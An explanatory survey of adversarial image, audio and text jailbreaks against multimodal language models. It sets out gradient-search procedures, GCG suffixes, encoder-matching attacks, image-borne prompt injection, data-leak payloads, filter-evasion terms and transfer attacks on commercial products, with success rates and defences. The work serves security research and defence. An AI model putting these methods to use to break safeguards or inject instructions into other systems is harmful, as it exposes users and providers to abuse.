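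6. Let the model answer normally. If the answer opens with "This is a dog", stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In the usual form, steps 3 to 5 are

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_k - \eta \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and only the picture changes.

Carlini and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph and allowed up to 500 steps. They set $\epsilon$ so high that the projection hardly restricted the search, and measured how far each successful image had moved from its starting point. Only step 3 requires white-box access. For it, the researchers had to build a version of each model that could pass gradients from the output back to the pixels.

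### Text searches that failed

Before turning to images, Carlini and colleagues tried two existing text-search methods for a similar goal, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA searches directly for good token substitutions, while GBDA treats the choice of tokens as continuous and converts the result back into tokens. Each could alter up to 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question. Chat software inserts its own marker between the user's message and the reply, so the attacker's tokens never came directly before the reply.

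| Model | Safety training | ARCA, before / after the question | GBDA, before / after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% / 84% | 12% / 16% |
| LLaMA | No | 2% / 61% | 1% / 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% / 8% | 0% / 1% |

Vicuna is a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations. The low attack success rates against it could mean either that safety training worked or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that existed. To tell these explanations apart, Carlini and colleagues built a test in which every problem had a known solution.

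Carlini and colleagues took short phrases from Wikipedia, put huge numbers of token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token the model produced next. The model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but it may continue "The first name [Barack" with a closing bracket. They chose continuations that appeared about once in a million tries and tested whether each attack could find any preceding text that would produce them. Brute force had already found at least one answer to every problem, so a perfect attack would score 100%.

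ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems, or 30.6% with ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3.1% and 9.5%. The problems used GPT-2, which the earlier results suggest is an easier target than Vicuna. Since both attacks miss most of the known solutions even on GPT-2, their failure on a harder model doesn't show that the model is safe.

The test did not establish whether any text could make Vicuna produce harmful replies. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search might find such text, partly because their image attacks had shown that some inputs to the language model did produce harmful replies.

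### The image results

The image search succeeded every time on four model variants. The table gives the mean $L_2$ distortion, the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values. The last column converts this to an average change on the usual scale of 0 to 255, under assumptions explained after the table.

| Model | Success rate | Mean $L_2$ distortion | Average change per colour value |
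|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 | 2.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction-tuned | 100% | 2.51 | 1.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, also trained on human preferences | 100% | 2.71 | 1.8 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 | 0.6 |

The extra training on human preferences made no clear difference. The distortions for the two versions of MiniGPT-4 differ by 0.20, while their standard deviations are 1.45 and 2.12. The attack needed the smallest distortions on LLaVA. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but their figures give a factor of 4.5 at most.

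They state neither the size of the pictures nor the scale of the pixel values, so any conversion is conditional. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, give 224 by 224 pixels for MiniGPT-4. If that holds for all four variants, a picture has $n = 150{,}528$ colour values, and the average change (strictly, the root mean square) is

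$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.86}{388} \approx 0.0022 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{3.91}{388} \approx 0.0101$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals 0.6 to 2.6 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. However, a caption in the paper's appendix suggests that the values may have been on the rescaled range that image encoders use, where one unit is about a quarter of the full range. The changes would then be about a quarter as large, and rounding to whole numbers when saving the image could erase many of them.

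The figures show how easy the search was, but they are little help in judging whether a person would notice the attack. The images started as random noise, and nobody would mistake them for photographs before or after the change.

The success rate also depends on a very simple judge, which counted any reply containing the chosen phrase as a success. The image search directly raised the probability of that phrase, so a score of 100% means the attacker could make the models say it. It does not measure how often they would give competent help with a harmful request. In the text experiments, Vicuna sometimes produced the phrase and then took it back, which still counted as a success. Carlini and colleagues found fewer than ten such cases among the replies they read.

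They also tried a few open-ended requests by hand. Given an attack image, MiniGPT-4 wrote an abusive letter of complaint instead of a restrained one, and it answered a question about a crime that it had previously refused to answer. The answer was poor advice, which they attributed to the model's limited ability. These examples show that the effect can spread beyond a single phrase, but not how often it does.

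### Why pixels are easier to search than words

A gradient accurately predicts the effect of only very small changes. The program can change every pixel value in an image slightly, recalculate the gradient and repeat, so many tiny improvements add up. Text tokens can't change in tiny steps, and replacing a whole token can be too large a jump for the prediction to hold.

Images also offer far more possible inputs than text. Qi and colleagues calculate that one image, which takes up 32 token positions in MiniGPT-4, has about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible versions, whereas 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary allow $10^{128}$ combinations. The larger space would make a blind search harder, but it gives a program that follows the gradient more ways to lower the loss.

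When Qi and colleagues ran a text search and an image search on the same objective, the text search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss. They warned that a better text method might narrow the gap, and GCG soon did. Zou, Wang and colleagues published GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* in July 2023, a month after the paper by Carlini and colleagues. Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote the GCG paper.

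GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising for each position in a suffix. Each round, it runs 512 single-token replacements drawn from those lists through the model and keeps the best. Over 500 rounds, it tests 256,000 candidates, while Carlini and colleagues' image attack needed at most 500 updates. The earlier method AutoPrompt worked similarly but chose one position in advance each round and tested replacements only there.

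That small difference had a large effect. GCG made Vicuna-7B produce exact target strings in 88% of cases, against 25% for AutoPrompt and 0% for GBDA. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%. The setup differed from that of Carlini and colleagues in that the attacker's tokens made up the whole user message, but the target strings were longer, averaging 16 tokens. The results supported the conjecture that text attacks had failed because the search was weak.

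For jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues used a target opening that expressed agreement and restated the request. A target of "Sure" alone would have rewarded suffixes that changed the subject to something harmless. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes an automatic scoring method that counts one of these jailbreaks as a success if the reply contains no phrase from a list of common refusals. This method makes different mistakes from the phrase lookup of Carlini and colleagues. It counts nonsense as a success and a fully compliant reply as a failure if the reply contains the word "illegal". Success rates from the two kinds of word list are therefore not comparable.

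### One image for many requests

Changing the target text in the loss changes what the attack does, while the search stays almost the same. Qi and colleagues wanted one image that would weaken a model's refusals in general. They collected 66 sentences insulting a few groups of people and humanity as a whole, and searched for the image that made all of them likely:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid x)$$

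Here $y_i$ is one of the sentences, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of permitted images. The formula contains no user request. The idea comes from prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by optimising its input on a few examples instead of retraining it. The examples here represented a model without safety training.

Qi and colleagues paired the image with each of 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies per instruction from the 13B version of MiniGPT-4, and checked the replies by hand. The table shows the share of replies that contained harmful content.

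| Type of instruction | Ordinary picture | Attack image, limit 16/255 | Attack image, no limit | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The image increased compliance with requests about violence, although none of the 66 sentences was an instruction for violence. The optimised text reduced compliance with those requests. The image was a universal attack, meaning that one input worked across many kinds of request.

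The first column shows that MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half the requests concerning disinformation and violence, so its refusals were weak to begin with. The categories were also small, and the percentages in the last row are consistent with a category of only three instructions. A second test gives better evidence, and it used a more carefully trained model, a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. An image computed for this model raised the share of toxic continuations from 9.2% to 52.3% on 1,225 text openings chosen to provoke them, according to an automated classifier.

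### Forcing chosen words, through images and sound

Qi and colleagues used their image for jailbreaks. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of calculation to prompt injection through pictures and recordings. The attacker can't know in advance what the user will ask, so the program optimises for likely requests, such as a request to describe the picture.

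The first attempt, adding the instruction to the input as written or spoken words, failed on both targets, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Making the encoder's output for a picture match the vectors of a written instruction also failed, because the two kinds of vectors were too far apart. The successful method skipped this matching and used teacher forcing to optimise the input until the model's final output was the attacker's text.

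This made two attacks possible. In the first, the model replies with text chosen by the attacker. One recording made PandaGPT output a phishing message. The second attack works through the conversation history. The picture makes the model begin its first reply by saying it will follow an instruction, such as talking like a pirate. The software adds that reply to the history it sends with every later question, so the model receives the instruction again each time and tends to follow it. LLaVA could still answer questions about what the picture showed.

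PandaGPT also has an audio encoder, and the program adjusted recordings in the same way as it adjusted pixels. In one example, a doctored recording made the model mention Italy in its answers.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues present these as proofs of concept. They give no success rates and set no limit on the size of the changes. The user can also notice the second attack, because the instruction appears in the model's first reply. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) describes a later method that steers how the model answers without making it repeat an instruction. In one case, MiniGPT-4 refused a written request to talk like a certain character but complied when the instruction came through an image.

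### Measured control over the output

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, supplied the missing measurements for images. They describe any behaviour as a function $B$ that gives the desired output for each user request $c$, and search for one image that produces it across a large set $C$ of requests:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, c, B(c)), \, B(c)\big)$$

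$M$ is the model's prediction under teacher forcing, so it also takes the target $B(c)$ as an input. If $B(c)$ is "This is a dog" for every request, the image should make the model give that reply whatever the user asks. Bailey and colleagues used 52,000 ordinary instructions as requests and tested the images with a fixed target sentence on 1,000 others. They attacked a LLaVA model built on the 13B version of Llama 2.

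The images were designed to make the model reply with a fixed sentence, copy the user's message into a command that would email it to the attacker, comply with harmful requests, or answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

| Limit on the change to each colour value | Fixed sentence | Leaked message | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
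| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Text found by GCG | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | Not tested |

The fixed-sentence attack never worked with a limit of 2 steps out of 255, but almost always worked with a limit of 4. Carlini and colleagues' average changes were similar in size or smaller, but their pictures only had to produce a short phrase in reply to one prompt. Bailey and colleagues required the exact sentence in reply to requests not used in the search. They also rounded their pictures to whole pixel values before testing, so their results don't depend on changes too small to save.

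GCG was nearly as successful as the images at jailbreaks, but far less successful when the reply had to match a target sentence exactly. In many of these failures, the reply contained the target sentence followed by stray tokens.

The jailbreak column also shows that when an image is optimized to produce a chosen opening, a lower loss doesn't always mean a stronger attack. Removing the limit on changes to the image lowered the success rate from 90% to 64%, even though it gave the search more freedom. Bailey and colleagues read the failures and concluded that the image had become too good at producing the target opening, so the model wrote the agreeable first line and then didn't answer the question.

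For the false fact, Bailey and colleagues put the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome into a text prompt and recorded the probabilities the model then gave to every token. They then searched for an image that reproduced those probabilities without the prompt. Writing thousands of sample answers consistent with the claim would have been laborious, and the tower's location doesn't affect the answers to most questions. Even when the prompt doesn't change an answer, it shifts the probabilities slightly, so each example provides more information than the words alone.

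The best image also affected questions about related facts. When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. However, the test had only 20 questions, and the image reached 85% (17 questions) only when there was no limit on how much it could be changed. The smaller, less visible changes that worked for a fixed sentence were nearly useless here.

Bailey and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker controls only part of a picture, as an advertiser might on a page that an AI agent views through screenshots. A square covering 7% of the picture made the model produce the fixed sentence in 95% of cases if the square stayed in the same place. When its position varied at random, it had to cover 51% of the picture to succeed in 98% of cases. The attack would therefore be much harder for an advertiser who can't predict where the advertisement will appear.

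### Sound and text optimised together

All the image experiments above used models from 2023, so their success rates are out of date. In a more recent study, *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) attacked four open models that take both sound and text. They had first paired known jailbreak texts with silence or noise by hand, which helped on one model, Qwen2 Audio, but had no effect on other models, such as Gemini. After much effort searching for the right pair for each model, they used an optimiser instead.

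In each round of their joint attack, projected gradient descent adjusts the recording, and GCG then changes a token in the text suffix, taking the updated recording into account. The researchers ran the search on eight harmful requests and tested the result on 480 others, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

Krishnan and colleagues report that the joint attack's jailbreak rate was 1.5 to 20 times that of attacks through one input alone. The largest ratios come from cases where the single attacks rarely worked. The range can't apply to every comparison, because text alone with a 16-token suffix already succeeded on 90.9% of requests to Qwen2 Audio, which leaves no room for a 1.5-fold increase. Gemma 3N is more informative. A 64-token text suffix succeeded on only 3.0% of requests, and sound alone was also weak. The two together broke the model far more often, mainly when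 the recording was music, so testing each input separately would have made Gemma 3N look much safer than it was.

The text search used a reduced version of GCG that tried 32 candidates per round, compared with the 512 Zou and colleagues used. A larger text search alone might have done better on Gemma 3N, which would make the gain from adding sound look smaller.

Attacks using only sound were consistently weaker than attacks using only text, even though sound is continuous, which makes the search for an attack easier. The comparison was uneven, because the program could change the recording only very slightly but could choose almost any tokens for the suffix. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the speech encoder also dampens small changes.

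The joint search is slow because the model must reprocess the recording for every text candidate. In a sequential version, GCG first finds a suffix without using any audio, and projected gradient descent then adjusts the recording with that suffix fixed. This cut computing time by a factor of four to six. The success rate was about 10 percentage points lower on average, but the gap shrank with longer suffixes. In some settings the sequential version did better, perhaps because the two searches no longer interfered with each other.

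### From open models to deployed systems

A worst-case search can prove that a harmful input exists, but it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter one. A failed search doesn't prove that there is none, as the test with known solutions showed. The models attacked with images and sound in these studies were small and open, mostly with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Carlini and colleagues note that their method can't be applied directly to closed models such as GPT-4. Researchers have to test separately whether an image computed on one model works on another.

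These attacks add little for a person who wants harmful text from an open model. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a person could download the original model, from before its safety training, and ask it directly. Prompt injection is the more practical threat, because the victim is someone else. Many companies build products on open models, and an attacker who works out which model a product uses can download the same weights, compute an image and post it where the product will process it. According to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), current prompt-injection filters examine text but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

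Products often resize or compress a picture before the model receives it, which may still disrupt the attack, intentionally or not. Qi and colleagues tested a deliberate defense called DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to restore it. When the attack image's pixels could be changed without limit, DiffPure cut the share of toxic continuations on MiniGPT-4 from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, about the same as the 34.8% for an ordinary picture. It was less reliable against the faintest attack image they tried, cutting the rate from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on how much noise they added.

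Bailey and colleagues found that the square patches computed to work in any position still worked after heavy noise and JPEG compression, even though the optimization had included neither. This may be because the patches had developed large shapes and even legible text. An attacker who knew how a product processes images could include those steps in the optimization.

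## Attacks that need only the image encoder

Computing the images in the previous section required the weights of the whole model. Many multimodal models, however, contain an image encoder that anyone can download, and *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2024) showed that the encoder alone can be enough. The researchers changed a harmless-looking picture until the encoder gave it almost the same vector as a forbidden picture, and they computed these changes without using the language model.

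### Matching one picture to another

Suppose an attacker wants a model to take a cat for a dog and knows that the model contains CLIP. The attacker picks a photograph of a dog as the target and runs the following search:

1. Run the dog photograph through CLIP's image encoder and store its vector.
2. Run the cat picture through the same encoder.
3. Calculate the distance between the two vectors.
4. Work backwards through the encoder to find how each colour value in the cat picture affects that distance.
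5. Change the colour values to shorten the distance, and return to step 2 until it falls below a set threshold.

With $E$ for the encoder and $\mathcal{B}$ for the set of permitted pictures, the search looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in \mathcal{B}} \; \|E(x) - E(x_{\text{dog}})\|_2$$

The $L_2$ distance, which earlier measured changes to pixels, here measures how far apart two vectors are. The formula includes neither a question nor a reply. Shayegani and colleagues stopped the search at a distance of about 0.3, which they had found by experiment to be close enough. The search usually took 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor in Google Colab.

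The method works because the language model never receives the pixels, only what the encoder and connector make of them. LLaVA's connector is linear, which means it multiplies the encoder's vector by a fixed matrix $W$. Therefore

$$\|W E(\hat{x}) - W E(x_{\text{dog}})\|_2 \le \|W\| \cdot \|E(\hat{x}) - E(x_{\text{dog}})\|_2$$

where $\|W\|$ is the most that the connector can stretch any vector. The attacker doesn't need to know $W$, because shrinking the distance on the right also shrinks the limit on the left. If the distance reached zero, the language model would receive the same input from both pictures, and no safety training could teach it to treat them differently.

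At a distance of 0.3 the two inputs are only similar, so the researchers had to check how the model interpreted them. In one harmless test, the target was a photograph of a man on a bicycle. LLaVA described a cyclist in the altered picture, answered questions about his backpack and helmet, and also called the picture "colorful, swirly".

The swirls suggest that these pictures can look odd to a person too. The search can start from noise, a white background or an ordinary picture, and the published algorithm doesn't limit how much each colour value can change. The result looks harmless in that it doesn't resemble the forbidden target. An attacker who wanted the cat picture to pass for an untouched photograph would have to add a limit $\epsilon$ on these changes, and the picture's embedding might then not get as close to the dog's.

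### A vague question and a hidden subject

To jailbreak a model, the attacker splits a forbidden request between the text and the picture. The text asks about "the object in the picture", and the picture supplies the subject. In a harmless version, a user sends the altered cat picture and asks what the animal in it eats. The model answers about dogs, although the word "dog" appears nowhere and no dog is visible. If the hidden subject were forbidden, a text filter would still have only a vague question to check, and an image filter might not recognise that subject in the picture.

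FigStep splits requests in a similar way, using visible printed words. Shayegani and colleagues found that the split alone was often enough, as models would answer a vague question paired with the undisguised target picture. They attribute this to safety training that covered only text. The optimisation adds concealment, but it doesn't always succeed. For some abstract subjects, the target picture worked reliably but the altered picture did not, because the optimisation had failed to transfer the subject to it.

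The attacker can reuse an altered image because the calculation doesn't involve a question or reply. The altered cat picture would work equally well with questions about a dog's diet, exercise or vet bills, and the same vague questions would work with a picture altered to resemble a horse. However, the attacker can't control the wording of the reply. Matching an encoding only makes the model likely to talk about a dog, whereas Bailey and colleagues, who had access to the whole model, could make a reply match a chosen sentence exactly.

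### Results for four kinds of target

Shayegani and colleagues tested the attack on two open models, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, using eight categories of content that OpenAI prohibits, including violence and harassment. For each category they made eight altered pictures, paired each with two vague requests, and collected 25 replies per pair from each model. Each percentage below is based on 800 of the resulting 6,400 replies.

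| What the altered picture had to match | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| The vector of a written phrase, from CLIP's text encoder | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| A picture of printed words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| A picture of objects | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| A picture with both words and objects | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The failed attack in the top row uses text as its target. CLIP encodes text as well as pictures, so an attacker can aim for the vector of the word "dog" instead of that of a dog photograph. CLIP's training only has to place a dog photograph closer to "dog" than to other labels, so all the picture vectors can still lie in one region and all the text vectors in another. This separation is known as the modality gap. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that a picture optimised towards a text vector ends up far from where real pictures lie, so the language model can't interpret it. Bagdasaryan and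 colleagues encountered the same gap when they tried to match pictures to written instructions.

The top row also serves as a control. The same vague requests almost never drew harmful replies when the picture failed to convey a subject, so the attack's success in the other rows must have depended on the picture. However, the tables give no success rate for the full requests written in plain text, so they don't show how much more often the attack succeeds than asking directly.

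The three picture targets had similar success rates. Each rate covers only two altered pictures per category, too few to establish that adding objects to words caused the gain of two or three points. Automatic toxicity scores differed more between targets. On LLaMA-Adapter V2, the average score from Perspective, a toxicity-rating service, was 33 for printed words, 36 for objects and 47 for both together. Attacks with similar success rates can therefore differ in how offensive the replies are.

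The researchers report that three volunteers judged the replies without seeing the inputs and agreed closely with each other. In an appendix, however, the researchers write that they did all the labelling themselves because the content was harmful, so it is unclear how independent the judges were. The standard for success was fairly strict, since a reply that only described the forbidden object did not count.

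LLaMA-Adapter V2 resisted more often, which Shayegani and colleagues attribute to its poorer understanding of pictures, not to better safety. A mismatched encoder may be another reason. The team computed the attack pictures for LLaMA-Adapter V2 on a small version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and those for LLaVA on a larger one. But *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the larger type, ViT-L, as LLaMA-Adapter V2's encoder. If the tested copy contained ViT-L, the attacker used a related encoder instead of the model's own, and the 60% rates partly measure how well the attack transfers between encoders.

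Both models date from 2023, so the rates are historical.

### Objects hide better than instructions

The same technique can be used for prompt injection. In one test, the user made a harmless request, such as for an email asking for a day off, in a conversation that included a third party's picture. The attack succeeded if the model fulfilled the request and included the picture's hidden subject in its response. It succeeded in 75% to 81% of attempts on LLaVA, depending on the kind of target, and in 36% to 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2.

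Hiding a command was much harder. Shayegani and colleagues used pictures of short written instructions as targets, then asked the model to read the text in the altered picture. At the usual level of randomness, LLaVA obeyed an instruction to talk like a pirate in 12% of tries and the most successful of the four instructions in 21%. With almost no randomness, those rates rose to 62% and 79%, but the other two instructions still worked in no more than 14% of tries. LLaMA-Adapter V2 never obeyed any instruction in more than 12% of tries.

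They give two reasons. CLIP learned mostly from pictures of real things, so the matching preserves the meaning of "bike" well but not that of words such as "say" or "happy". The models had also been trained to describe pictures rather than follow instructions in them, and they often read even the undisguised instruction without following it. An attacker with access to the whole model can avoid both problems by optimising directly for the desired reply, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with their own pirate instruction.

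### Frozen encoders and closed products

When a model uses a public image encoder and keeps it frozen, the encoder is identical to the copy on the internet. The 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues, which has the same first author as *Jailbreak in pieces*, reports that the attack still worked after LLaVA's developers replaced its language model, Vicuna, with Llama 2. This was possible because the attacker had computed the images without using Vicuna. The FigStep results suggest that Llama 2 had stricter safety training than Vicuna. The survey gives no success rates, so Llama 2 may still have blocked some attacks that Vicuna let through.

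When several models share an encoder, an attacker can also compute one picture that puts all of them at risk. Of the 13 open models that Liu and colleagues list, four use CLIP's ViT-L and five use ViT-g from EVA-CLIP, another public encoder. A picture that matches its target on ViT-g should match it in all five models, provided that their developers left the encoder unchanged and prepare pictures in the same way. Each model's response would still depend on its language model and connector.

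The abstract of the first version of *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) singled out closed models that contain CLIP as a danger. The final abstract omits this, and an appendix to the final version reports that the jailbreaks did not work reliably on two closed products, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard. Both services blocked the original forbidden pictures and let the altered ones through, but the models interpreted the altered pictures as something else entirely, in one case a glazed donut on a table. The researchers didn't know which encoders the two services used, and the paper describes the attack as nearly random without that knowledge.

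The public doesn't know how many of today's commercial models still contain a frozen public encoder. Liu and colleagues note that providers of commercial applications don't share such details with users. An outsider could test a model by sending it a picture computed on a public encoder and checking whether its answer describes the hidden subject. Success would suggest that the model uses the same encoder or a similar one. Failure would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a product may resize or filter the picture first.

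### Black-box or gray-box

Researchers disagree about what to call this attack. In their 2023 survey, Shayegani and colleagues classify it as a black-box attack, but also write that a frozen public encoder gives the attacker "essentially white-box access to this component". The two statements are consistent if "black-box" describes access to the language model, the part with the safety training. On that reading, the label implies that a developer can't stop the attack by keeping the language model secret.

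Jain and colleagues define gray-box access by how much of the whole target the attacker has, whichever part it is, so one component can be enough. From this label, the same developer would learn that the attack depends on the attacker having part of the target, and that keeping the encoder private might stop it.

Liu and colleagues define gray-box access more broadly, as having either the gradients of the target's image encoder or a surrogate model of similar structure and function. This definition groups attacks by how they are computed, since neither attacker computes gradients on the full target. But an attacker with a surrogate may know nothing about the target's internals, and the survey also mentions substitute models among its black-box tools, so its gray-box and black-box categories overlap.

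The term "partial access" is best reserved for attackers who have a component of the target model, as the experiments on Bing and Bard show. The researchers ran the same program on the same encoder that they had used to attack LLaVA. That encoder is part of LLaVA but was only a surrogate for Bing and Bard, where the attack failed. Attacks on commercial models through surrogates can succeed, but they require different methods.

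The choice of label also affects counts of published work. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 a mixture. Reclassifying four encoder attacks would either double the gray-box group or empty it, so these totals are weak evidence of how much research has gone into attacks with partial access.

### Captioners and output probabilities

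An attacker might also have access to components other than the encoder. Some agents, for example, pass each picture through a separate captioning model and add the caption to the main model's prompt. If the captioner is public, an attacker can compute gradients through all of it, including its text output, so the methods for attacking a whole model apply to the captioner alone. The attacker could make it caption a cat as "a dog on a sofa", and the main model would receive that caption as ordinary text.

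A captioner could be more useful to an attacker than an encoder. Matching encodings worked badly for written commands, but a caption is made of words, so the attacker can try to make it contain an instruction. A text-only main model has to rely on the caption, while one that also receives the picture may detect that the caption is wrong.

Output probabilities give a different kind of partial access. They show the attacker whether a change to the cat picture made "dog" more likely, but don't provide a gradient. Measuring the effect of each colour value separately in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would take over 150,000 queries for a single step, whereas an attacker with the encoder needs one backward pass. Practical methods therefore test random changes to many values at once. Liu and colleagues class such methods as black-box, while *SoK* calls access to log-probabilities gray-box.

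### Filters and hardened encoders

An altered picture has nearly the same vector as its target, so a developer could try to catch it by comparing each incoming picture's vector with the vectors of forbidden phrases and blocking the picture if any similarity exceeds a threshold. Shayegani and colleagues tried this on altered pictures with drug-related targets, using ten phrases suggested by GPT-3.5. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

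The similarities ranged from 0.16 to 0.22. Even an accurate description of the target scored only 0.29 to 0.35, because of the gap between text and picture vectors. A threshold of 0.29 would have caught none of the pictures. A threshold of 0.21 would have caught some, but the researchers expected it to also block many innocent pictures about medicine.

An attacker who expects such a filter can add a term to the search that penalises similarity to likely phrases. This lowered the similarities slightly but weakened the attack, so the filter offers some protection even when it can be evaded. On a set of drug-related requests to LLaVA, the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time without the extra term and 66.8% with it. The corresponding rates for LLaMA-Adapter V2 were 68.0% and 55.7%.

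Developers can also try to fix the encoder itself, which, as Ye and colleagues point out, has no robust defences if it stays frozen. In adversarial training, a program attacks a model during training so that the model learns to resist. For an encoder alone, the objective could be

$$\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_x \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|E_\phi(x+\delta) - E_0(x)\|_2^2$$

where $E_0$ is the original encoder and $E_\phi$ the hardened one. The inner search finds the small change that moves a picture's vector furthest from where it should be, and training then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that movement. Ordinary pictures should keep roughly their old vectors, so the developer might not have to retrain the language model.

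Shayegani and colleagues doubt that adversarial training is practical for whole multimodal models. Training billions of parameters this way is expensive, earlier work found that it can make networks less accurate, and developers would need a large collection of attack images paired with safe replies. Training only the encoder this way would be less expensive and require no replies. It could still reduce accuracy, because an encoder that ignores small changes may also miss small details.

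The objective also covers only changes up to $\epsilon$, while the published attack sets no such limit. If a developer released the hardened encoder, attackers could search on it directly, although the search might be harder. Otherwise, they would have to go back to using surrogates. *Jailbreak in pieces* does not test a hardened encoder, so its success rates apply only to ordinary CLIP.

Based on their own trials, the researchers considered it easier and more effective to clean up the picture before encoding it, or to check the reply before the user sees it, but they give no figures. Checking replies suits this attack in particular because the picture can't control the reply's wording or format. An attacker could still use the accompanying text to request the answer in code and get it past the check, but the researchers did not try this.

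## Images computed on one model and used on another

An attacker who has no access to any part of the target model can compute an image on surrogate models, without querying the target, and hope that it transfers. Researchers had reason to expect transfer, because images that fool one image classifier often fool others, and the text suffixes that Zou and colleagues computed on open models also worked on closed ones, including GPT-4. But the images that Shayegani and colleagues computed on CLIP failed on Bing and Bard. Later results depend heavily on the attacker's goal. By 2025, images that make a model misdescribe a picture worked on some leading commercial models in most attempts. Images that make a model comply with harmful requests have transferred much less reliably, and some reported success rates shrink after subtracting the rate at which the same requests succeed without the image.

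### Several surrogates at once

An image computed on a single surrogate may exploit a quirk that no other model shares. Attackers therefore often use several surrogates together, called an ensemble, and add up their losses. For the cat that should pass for a dog, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_j(x+\delta, \text{“dog”}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

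where $L_j$ is the loss on surrogate $j$. At each step, the program calculates a gradient on every surrogate, adds the gradients, and adjusts the pixels.

Suppose there are three surrogates. A change that lowers the loss by 2 on one of them but raises it by 1.5 on each of the others raises the total loss by 1, so the search avoids it. A change that lowers the loss by 0.5 on each of the three lowers the total by 1.5. The search therefore favours changes that work on every surrogate, and the attacker hopes that they also work on the target.

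Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, use the same idea for universal jailbreaks. With $q_n$ for a harmful request, $y_n$ for a compliant reply and $p_j$ for the probabilities on surrogate $j$, their loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_j(y_n \mid q_n, x)$$

The sum over requests is there to make the image universal, and the sum over surrogates to make it transfer.

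### False descriptions on commercial models

*How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, 2023) reports an early test on commercial products. Dong's group computed images on open models, sent them to Bard and checked whether Bard described them wrongly. The group compared an image embedding attack, which changed the vectors that open image encoders produced, with a text description attack, which changed the wording that complete open models produced. The study's code repository, *Attack Bard* (Dong, 2023), gives the success rates.

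| Pictures sent to Bard | Wrong description | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 1% |
| Image embedding attack | 22% | 5% |
| Text description attack | 10% | 1% |

Li and colleagues describe a way to improve transfer in which the search looked for images in a flat part of the loss, where small changes weaken the attack only slightly, and varied each image's frequency content as it ran. The reasoning is that an image that works only with one exact setting of its pixels is less likely to work on a different model.

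The same approach had a success rate of 26% on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu. The Decoder, a news site, reported that GPT-4V did worse than Bard because it often gave a vague description where Bard blocked the request. Blocking can explain only a little of the gap, because Bard refused just 5% of the altered pictures. If it had got all of those wrong, its error rate would still have been 27%.

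Bard also used filters to detect faces and toxic content before describing an image. Dong's group computed separate images to get past these filters and evaded the toxicity filter in 36% of cases. Such filters are themselves models, so an attacker can use surrogates against them in the same way. Google has since replaced Bard, so all these rates are historical.

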